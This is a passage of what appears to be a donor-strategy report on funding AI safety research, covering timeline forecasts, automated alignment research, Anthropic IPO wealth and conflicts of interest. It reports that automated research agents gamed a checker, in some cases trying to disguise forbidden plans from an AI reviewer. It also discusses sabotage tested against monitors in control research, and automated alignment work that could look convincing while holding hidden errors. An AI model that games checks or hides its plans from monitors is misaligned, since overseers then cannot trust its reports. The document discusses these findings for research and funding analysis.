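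Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

The slow forecasts come from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their views from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

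| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
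| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A company could have AI that writes all its software years before AI outperforms most lawyers and accountants, and the institute's question also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists. But the two groups also disagree about timing. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and such AI is much the same thing as the institute's AGI.

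The panel's answers still leave some chance that AGI comes early. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%.

Progress in 2026 has been faster than both groups expected. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the longest software task any AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. METR's figures also imply that AI is already speeding up progress more than Lifland and colleagues expected. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

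The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's report, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR itself would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a fair reason, but hardly anyone has seen the evidence behind a large change in the most-watched forecasts.

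A donor can reasonably assume a deadline about three years away as the main case, while allowing a substantial chance that it is much later. It would be rash to plan everything around 2027 or to plan for 2050.

### The trend in task length

Many of the fast forecasts started from METR's "time horizons", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times skilled people on each task in a collection of mostly software tasks, then has AI agents try the same tasks, six times each. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

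GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Among recent models, the horizon has doubled roughly every four months.

In April, Kokotajlo assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year of human work, or 2,000 hours. That is about 645 times Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, or a little over nine doublings. A simple extrapolation puts the deadline in mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, and in late 2031 if each takes seven. The deadline would be earlier if AI speeds up its own development, but forecasters disagree strongly about how much to allow for that.

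Errors in measuring today's models matter less than their size suggests. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. That thirteenfold range is fewer than four doublings, so it moves the date by only about 15 months. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that the best models fail.

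A more serious problem is that the tasks cover only self-contained work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR also compares the agents with people who are new to the task and so take longer than an employee who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

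A statistical check supports the trend, if the measure behind it is accepted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this particular problem doesn't affect the growth since late 2024, when the best models passed 30 minutes.

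The trend is more doubtful for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data covers only four months at one company, but it comes from the kind of work an automated researcher would have to do.

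METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

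For a donor to safety research, this difference matters more than the exact date. AI may automate much of ordinary AI development well before it can do the parts of safety research that depend on judgement. In that case, the safety research would be needed before AI could provide the cheap labour expected to help with it.

### Which grants pay off in time?

A grant does no good until the people it funds produce something useful. The table subtracts that delay from a deadline three years away, and from one a year away, which is roughly what the November forecasts imply. The delays are rough estimates and exclude the months AI developers then need to adopt a finding.

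| Grant | Delay before useful results | Useful time in three years | Useful time in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for an established team | 1–3 months | 33–35 months | 9–11 months |
| An experienced researcher who leaves an AI company | 3–9 months | 27–33 months | 3–9 months |
| A newcomer to the field | 12–18 months | 18–24 months | None |
| An extra cohort on a training programme | 18–24 months | 12–18 months | None |
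| A new institute | 12–36 months | 0–24 months | None |
| A doctorate | 24–36 months to the first solid papers, about five years to finish | 0–12 months | None |

A three-year deadline still leaves time for some grants that are slow to produce research. A newcomer hired this winter could do about two years of useful work. A training programme is still worthwhile if it can expand soon, but its mentors lose research time at the start, and its trainees join the field only in the second half of the three years.

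New institutes vary most in how long they take to produce results. Resolution started with researchers who already worked together on alignment, so it might produce results within a year. An institute that has to recruit mathematicians, teach them about AI and find problems that suit them could easily take three. Doctorates take longest, because a student who applies now would usually start next autumn and finish around 2032.

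If the deadline is one year away, money can buy little except computing power and the work of people who already know the subject. A donor who fully accepts the November forecasts should fund established teams or work that might delay the deadline.

But nobody knows the deadline, so a slow grant loses only part of its value. In August, Halstead thought there was a 40% chance that the automated coder would come after January 2030. If a grant does good only after that date, and only if the automated coder hasn't arrived, it has to do 2.5 times as much good in those cases to match a grant that does good at once. The early support for what became MATS probably exceeded that threshold many times over, but most doctorates wouldn't reach it. If the expert panel's dates are right, though, a doctorate loses very little of its value.

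The deadline also differs by kind of work. People will still have to decide what automated researchers should work on and whether to believe their results. Once those researchers exist, people trained to make these decisions may become more useful, while people trained to run routine experiments may not be needed.

### What a slowdown would do

All these forecasts would change if AI companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project has said since August that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible.

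OpenAI's pauses in 2026 probably moved the deadline by weeks at most, since they affected only one company, which had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR was working inside Anthropic at the time and continued until 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the old rate in October, the month after Amodei's call. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

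A substantial slowdown in AI progress would most help grants that take a long time to produce results. With three years left, a newcomer who needs 18 months to become useful has 18 useful months. A two-month pause across the industry would raise this to 20, a gain of 11%. If the industry halved its pace and three years became six, the same person would have 54 useful months, three times as many, and doctorates would become a reasonable investment again. Computing power that starts to help after two months would gain proportionally less, with its useful months about doubling from 34 to 70.

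A donor can't count on a slowdown in AI progress. But if there is a good chance of one, it makes little sense to close the training programmes just because they would help too late at the present pace, since they would take years to rebuild. A slowdown would also need people to verify it. McCandlish says Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and they have to come from the small group of people who can already do this work.

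### Buying research from AI systems

The case for saving money rests on the hope that AI systems will soon do safety research for a small fraction of what people cost. The best evidence for this hope comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the experiment, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten well-known faults, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. The target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

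For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A separate AI system checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and another program scored the result on three to five tests. To score well, a method had to improve the model on every test. The agents shared their results and tried again.

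The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents didn't eliminate the faults, though. In two runs on flattery, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

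The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. With that many attempts, the best score will be partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the check on general abilities, but a second try might have changed that.

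The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, almost 40 times the roughly $4 an hour it cost to run an agent. The total costs were closer, since five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the chips, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200. So for about the price of one untested human idea, the agents produced a tested method, the best of about 150. That is a bargain if the work consists of trying many methods and measuring which works best.

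In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The result suggests that a weaker model can do much of the routine work of aligning its successor. But two of the paper's three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through heavy further training, which is when many of the troubling behaviours of 2026 seem to have developed.

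### Research without a score

Agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

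They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started from hypotheses close to those of the original authors. But they tested those hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction.

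More money wouldn't have helped the two agents, because both finished with over half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. A donor who saves $10 million to buy research from agents like these would get many bad papers.

The study covers only two papers, neither about safety, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Six days is also a short time to match work that originally took months. But when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions using OpenAI's own agent software, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, though METR's November result on designing tests suggests that the weakness had not gone away by then.

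Anthropic's own figures seem to support the opposite conclusion. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

That growth is remarkable even if the exact number is uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that progress came mainly from AI assisting people rather than contributing on its own. Both accounts could be true if Claude leads many small, well-defined pieces of work inside projects that people direct. The 26% would then be weak evidence about who could lead the rest, which is probably harder. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's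 AI research, and only part of that is safety research.

### Is AI labour getting cheaper?

A donor needs to know the cost of a completed piece of research, because a lower price per hour or per word doesn't help if agents need more hours and words to finish a job. The evidence on that cost is conflicting.

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 worth of people's time, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000.

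GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest horizon was $3,300. Within about a year, AI went from useless on this task to competitive on a small budget, which is a very large fall in price.

At larger budgets, the newer models still did worse than people. If Opus 4.8 spent its whole $10,000, its 1.5% gain cost about $6,700 per percentage point, more than two and a half times the human price. Later improvements cost more than the first ones. Total spending on AI labour can also rise while the price of any given task falls, because people use better models for bigger jobs. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI heavily for a reading task that nobody would have attempted two years earlier.

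A donor who waits should expect to pay less for tasks that AI can do today, but there is no price to extrapolate for tasks that no AI can yet do well.

### What can be checked

Most of the difference between the two experiments comes from whether their results were easy to check. Ease of checking is also the best guide to which part of safety research is worth saving money for.

Researchers can cheaply test whether a model resists known attacks, corrects a user who is wrong, expresses uncertainty when it lacks the answer, or ignores instructions hidden in a web page. They can run thousands of examples and count the failures. In AI control research, they can have one model attempt sabotage, then measure how often a monitor catches it.

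Other questions have no such score, and there is no test at all for a fault that nobody has noticed. It is hard to check whether a model that behaves well has the goals its developers intended or has learned to recognise tests. It is also hard to check arguments that a method will still work on a much more capable system, or choices about what to study next.

Automated research on such questions could do harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next. They worry that, even if the AI doesn't sabotage the work, the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then go ahead with a more powerful system, wrongly confident that it is safe. If the research had clearly failed to find a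 solution, the developer would at least have had a reason to stop.

Agents may also learn to satisfy the checker instead of solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of these became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the tests gave the reviewers an independent way to judge their work.

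Work that is hard to check limits how much money AI labour can save. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 million, half for work that is easy to check and half for work that is hard to check. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper and the second half costs the same, the total falls to $55 million, and a dollar buys 1.8 times as much as before. Even if the easily checked work became free, it would have to make up 80% of the programme's original cost for a dollar to buy five times as much.

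Nobody has measured that share for safety research. It is probably high for training methods and monitoring, and low for theory and for judging whether a whole system is safe to release. Further AI progress may raise it, since better models might learn to judge arguments well. As an early sign of this, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, though those tests, too, used tasks with checkable answers.

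### What to save and what to buy now

Funders have the most reason to save money that they would otherwise pay people to search for training methods that improve results on existing tests. AI can already do much of that work cheaply, the price is likely to fall further, and AI companies have commercial reasons to do it themselves.

It makes least sense for the tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the ten faults, assembled the tests, decided what would count as cheating and kept one test hidden. The agents needed all of this. When they worked towards a single test instead of several, their methods didn't carry over to other tests.

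Cheaper AI labour makes good tests more valuable. Suppose a donor saves $100 million for AI labour, but without good tests only 10% of the resulting research can be trusted. That is $10 million worth of reliable work. If the donor instead spends $20 million now on tests, tools and the people to run them, and this raises the trustworthy share to 50%, the remaining $80 million buys $40 million worth. If AI labour then becomes ten times cheaper, the totals rise to $100 million and $400 million at today's prices. The second plan produces four times as much reliable work whatever AI labour costs. The percentages are invented, but spending the $20 million on tests first is better whenever it raises the trustworthy share by more than a quarter, which here means from 10% to above 12.5%.

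People who can judge uncheckable research are also worth paying for now, because they take the longest to train and AI seems furthest from replacing them. If the deadline is close, most new ones will finish training too late to help, so the best a donor can do is free the existing ones from other work, for example by paying for engineers, managers and AI assistance. Resolution already plans to spend part of its grant on automating research.

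The period in which savings would be most useful may be very short. Under the November forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in mid-2027 and AI that can automate all white-collar work before the end of that year, which would give a donor about six months to spend the money. A fund of $1 billion would have to pay out $167 million a month, through organisations that had never used automated researchers on that scale and had no time to learn from mistakes. If AI progress is slower and the period lasts five years, saving looks much better, because teams could try the new systems, find out where they fail and expand.

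Donors may not be able to buy the best AI labour during that time. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. If companies keep their strongest systems for their own work, or charge outsiders as much as they can, a large fund will buy second-best labour at a high price. Donated money also can't make a company assign its own automated researchers to safety.

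A donor who still wants to save for AI labour could promise the money to a particular team now and pay it out as the models improve. The team could then build its tests in advance, try each new model on a small budget and spend heavily only on work where the results prove reliable. It would also be wise to negotiate early access to new models while AI companies still want outside researchers to vouch for them.

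## What does the new wealth from AI companies mean for a gift made today?

Anthropic shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and that promise alone is worth about 60 times what the main funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

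Charities can spend very little of this wealth yet. Most of its owners haven't said what they will support, and its value changes daily with the share price.

### What the owners have promised

The founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values their pledge at $112 billion. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. Its value roughly tripled in eight months even though no one pledged more, and it could fall just as easily.

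About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds shares of its own. The matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which examines the document the company filed before listing.

In October, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company has since put about 847 million shares into it, which is 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half and stays there for several months. Anthropic owns the fund, and for now its board decides what the fund pays for.

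Anthropic says that the founders' pledge, the staff programme and the fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares, or about $300 billion at the offer price. Subtracting the pledge and the fund would leave somewhat over $100 billion for the staff programme, but the company hasn't published a breakdown. TechCrunch estimates all the commitments at only $156 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The founders' pledge and the fund alone are worth more than that at $83 a share, so the staff figure is very uncertain.

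The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page, values the stake at about $130 billion. That estimate is probably out of date, since it implies that OpenAI is worth only a third as much as Anthropic was at its offer price. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. Its current goal is to spend $1 billion within a year, and at that pace the money would last 25 years.

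### When charities could spend it

Many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. The founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and often 60. The limits apply to gifts as well as sales.

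| Source | Value on paper | How firm it is | When charities could spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | Voluntary pledges, which the founders can revoke | Mostly after November 2027 |
| Anthropic's staff, with matching | Perhaps $100bn | Some shares already donated | Mostly after spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Shares transferred, but Anthropic's board controls them | No date announced |
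| OpenAI Foundation | $130bn or more | The foundation owns the shares and has committed $25bn | Already paying grants |

These sums add up to a little over $400 billion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects about $40 billion a year, which would require the owners to pay out nearly a tenth of that total each year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure, $37 billion a year, in a May blog post, using what KSL calls "napkin math". If the owners paid out 5% a year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of an ordinary private foundation, the same wealth would provide about $20 billion a year.

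No one knows how much of that will go to AI safety. Anthropic says it does its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. As an example of what the new fund might support, it gives help for workers displaced by AI. Global poverty and animal welfare charities are also preparing for the money. But people who build advanced AI are far more likely than most rich people to think it is dangerous.

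The table below adds an assumed $40 billion a year to the $1.85 billion that existing funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. It uses the earlier formula, in which the exponent *e* measures how fast the value of the next dollar falls as spending grows.

| Share of the $40bn that goes to AI safety | Growth in AI safety funding | Value of the next dollar at *e* = 0.5, compared with today | At *e* = 1 | At *e* = 2 |
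|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2-fold | 91% | 82% | 68% |
| 5% | 2.1-fold | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| 20% | 5.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 4% |

If AI safety gets only 1% of the new wealth, that wealth barely affects when a donor should give. If it gets 20%, a later gift will do much less good than one made now, unless opportunities also improve a lot. The table covers AI safety broadly, and technical research would receive only part of the increase.

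### Is a dollar now worth more, or does it only start things sooner?

According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you care about, your own dollars are worth more now, and he planned his giving on that basis. In the middle case of the table, at *e* = 1, a dollar given today does about twice as much good as one given later.

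But the same expectation can make a gift look almost pointless. If new donors will soon fund every good project, paying for one today only starts it earlier. In September, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* that billionaires already "have most of the obvious things covered", though he advised his readers to give anyway, mainly where institutions can't.

Suppose a $1 million project will do 13 units of good per dollar if it starts now, or 10 if it starts in two years, when an Anthropic employee would fund it. If a donor funds it now, the employee can spend her $1 million on her next choice, which does 4 units per dollar. The donor has then added 3 units per dollar by starting the project early and 4 through the employee's next choice, for a total of 7. If the donor had instead invested the money at 10% a year and given it in two years, also at 4 units per dollar,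 the gift would have done about 4.8 units for each dollar originally invested.

Now suppose money becomes so plentiful that the employee's next choice does only 1 unit of good per dollar. The gift today is then worth 4 units per dollar, and saving is worth 1.2. Plentiful money therefore lowers the value of an early gift, but it lowers the value of saving even more. A donor who expects the new wealth to pay for everything has a reason to consider giving to another cause, such as global health, but not a reason to hold money for AI safety. (Cheap AI labour could still be such a reason.)

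The value of starting early depends mostly on how soon the decisive AI systems arrive. The founders' money could start reaching research groups in about two years, allowing one year for the lock-up and another for choosing grants. If the systems arrive in three years, a team that starts now has three years to work instead of the one it would have if it waited for the founders' money, so the early start provides two-thirds of its useful time. If the systems arrive in 20 years, the early start provides a tenth.

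The new donors may also take longer than that. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money might take years to give out because there are so few grantmakers. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all at first, because they are busy. The head of a company that manages charitable accounts told KSL he expects people who work in AI to give sooner, since they can already see its effects. That may be true of employees making small gifts, who only need to pick a charity, but the founders, whose shares of the pledge average $16 billion, will need staff to give that much away.

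Early gifts do the most when they build organisations that later donors can fund. Leicht makes this case for policy groups in Washington in *The Flood*. He expects new donors to find only a handful of organisations, then either give them more than they can use well or hold off. Technical research is probably in a better position, because Coefficient Giving has spent much of 2026 paying groups to expand and looking for founders. Each organisation it adds makes the next early gift a little less valuable, so the opportunity Kaufman saw in December 2025 has partly gone.

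Before the share restrictions end, a research group may reasonably expect donations from Anthropic staff in mid-2027 but be unable to hire until it has the money. A donor with cash could pay new employees' salaries for the first six months. The group would gain half a year, which is a lot under a three-year deadline, but the salaries after that would depend on shares that may fall in value.

### If the money never comes

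Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Callahan expects the founders to follow through eventually, partly because they will have more money than they could sensibly leave to their children. Even if he is right, a pledge without a deadline does little for someone who thinks the important years are 2027 to 2029.

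The share price is a more immediate worry. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50. They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and by 24 November they had fallen below the $83 offer price. Within four trading days, a valuation of the pledges based on the first trade was about a third too high.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and would have guessed higher, but both estimates are little better than hunches.

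An 80% fall from the offer price would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. That is still 12 times what all the main funders expect to give in 2026, so even a severe crash needn't leave the field short of money if the founders keep their word. But shareholders could be left with nothing if Anthropic can't pay its suppliers. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and it has agreed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from its partners.

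A crash would also hurt the funders who already support the field. Chen suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depend heavily on AI too. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the AI safety money that funders expect to give in 2026, so new and existing donors might cut back together. Stan observed in September that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

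After a crash, charities could probably keep what they had already received. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares, whereas administrators did claw back FTX grants. But this protects a charity only if it sells the shares promptly.

One of Chen's commenters suggests that funding for safety research would be worth much less after a crash. That makes sense if the companies crash because AI has stopped improving, since the danger would then be further away. But Anthropic could also lose its value because competitors give away models that are nearly as good, or because a government shuts it down in favour of a rival. AI would then keep advancing while the money for safety research disappeared.

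Only that second kind of crash gives a donor much reason to save. Suppose that if all goes well, new donors will make a dollar given in two years do half as much good as one given today. If AI keeps advancing but AI safety funding falls to 40% of today's level, a dollar given then will do 2.5 times as much good as one given today, assuming *e* = 1. If we ignore investment returns, saving beats giving now only if the chance of such a crash is above 25%. Claude's 10% estimate includes every kind of crash, so the chance of this kind is at most 10%, and most donors shouldn't save for this reason alone.

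Donors whose wealth is in AI shares should probably sell some early, even if that lowers their expected returns, because the shares would lose their value just when the field needed money most. An ordinary index fund offers only partial protection. Some Anthropic employees have told Chen or his commenters that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, and on the day Anthropic listed, the S&P 500 fell 2% amid doubts about AI spending.

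### Can AI wealth pay for independent research?

The findings of some safety research can cost AI companies a lot of money. A tester may find that a model isn't safe to release, or a study may strengthen the case for halting AI development. If people who own shares in those companies pay for the research, they have a financial reason to prefer other findings.

Anthropic's February 2026 safety framework calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, noted that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing, according to Transformer. Karnofsky co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. In this small field, donors, grantees and the people whose work is under review often know one another well.

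Donors can bias the field just by funding the groups they find sensible, even if they never ask anyone to change a result. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to favour testing, alignment research and practical governance, and to give little to groups such as MIRI and PauseAI that want development to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. An outsider can't easily check this, since a funder with no stake in Anthropic might also turn down a protest group that it thought ineffective. But if every large funder shares that judgement, the group still gets none of their money.

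Researchers may also censor themselves. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* had met Sam Bankman-Fried and felt reluctant to insult him even after FTX collapsed, in case he regained his influence. A donor with $16 billion to give away probably discourages criticism even more.

Gifts of shares also create a direct conflict of interest. A testing group that holds $50 million of Anthropic stock loses $2.5 million if its report lowers the price by 5%. Selling the shares as soon as they arrive removes this conflict, though the group will still want the donors to give again next year.

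There are good arguments on the other side. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees spending their money on improving their own industry, which they understand better than other causes. Some of these employees want to hold their companies to account. Astral Codex Ten reports that Pamela Mishkin has organised a coalition of staff from several AI companies to press their chief executives to keep their promises on pacing AI. Thousands of donors with different opinions could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient, provided they don't all ask it where to give.

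The best evidence would be a group funded by Anthropic wealth publishing something that seriously hurt Anthropic. Redwood, which took part in the report on the Hugging Face attack, gets money from Coefficient, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. But the report doesn't qualify, because it was about OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

The concern also applies much less to some research, such as developing better methods for reading a model's internal computations. These methods don't threaten any company's share price, and other researchers can check whether they work. The conflict of interest matters most where a finding could delay a release and outsiders can't repeat the test, as in investigations that depend on a company's private records.

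Recipients have very different rules about whose money they accept. METR, which does that kind of investigation, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and has declined other donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses gifts from the companies' employees, but it takes money from Coefficient, Transformer's main funder. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March, FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff.

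Some donors have also tried to reduce the conflict. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This answers the criticism that they fund safety research to make themselves richer. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it can give away less when their value falls, so the people who direct its grants have some reason to care about that value.

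Strict funding rules like METR's exclude much of the wealth that is about to enter the field, which makes gifts from other people more valuable. If an Anthropic founder can't give METR money, a retired dentist's gift to METR doesn't replace one the founder would have made next year. Groups that campaign for a halt are in a similar position if AI company staff won't support them. For donors with no ties to the industry, gifts to these organizations are the least likely to be made redundant by the new wealth.

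## Would the same money do more in policy work?

The opportunity cost of funding safety research is the good the same money would have done in its best alternative use. For people who worry mainly about AI, the main alternative is policy work. If research does 5 units of good per dollar and a lobbying campaign would have done 8, a donor who funds the research does 3 fewer units of good per dollar than they could have.

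Policy work consists of four activities. Researchers and advisers work out which rules would help and explain them to officials. Public advocates try to change what voters think. For example, MIRI will hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lobbyists ask legislators and officials to support or oppose particular measures. Election spending is meant to elect or defeat candidates.

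### Who can pay for politics

American law restricts which organisations can do these things. Most research groups in the field are 501(c)(3) charities, and donors can deduct gifts to them from their taxable income. Many advocacy groups instead register as 501(c)(4) social welfare organisations. They have much more political freedom, but their donors get no deduction.
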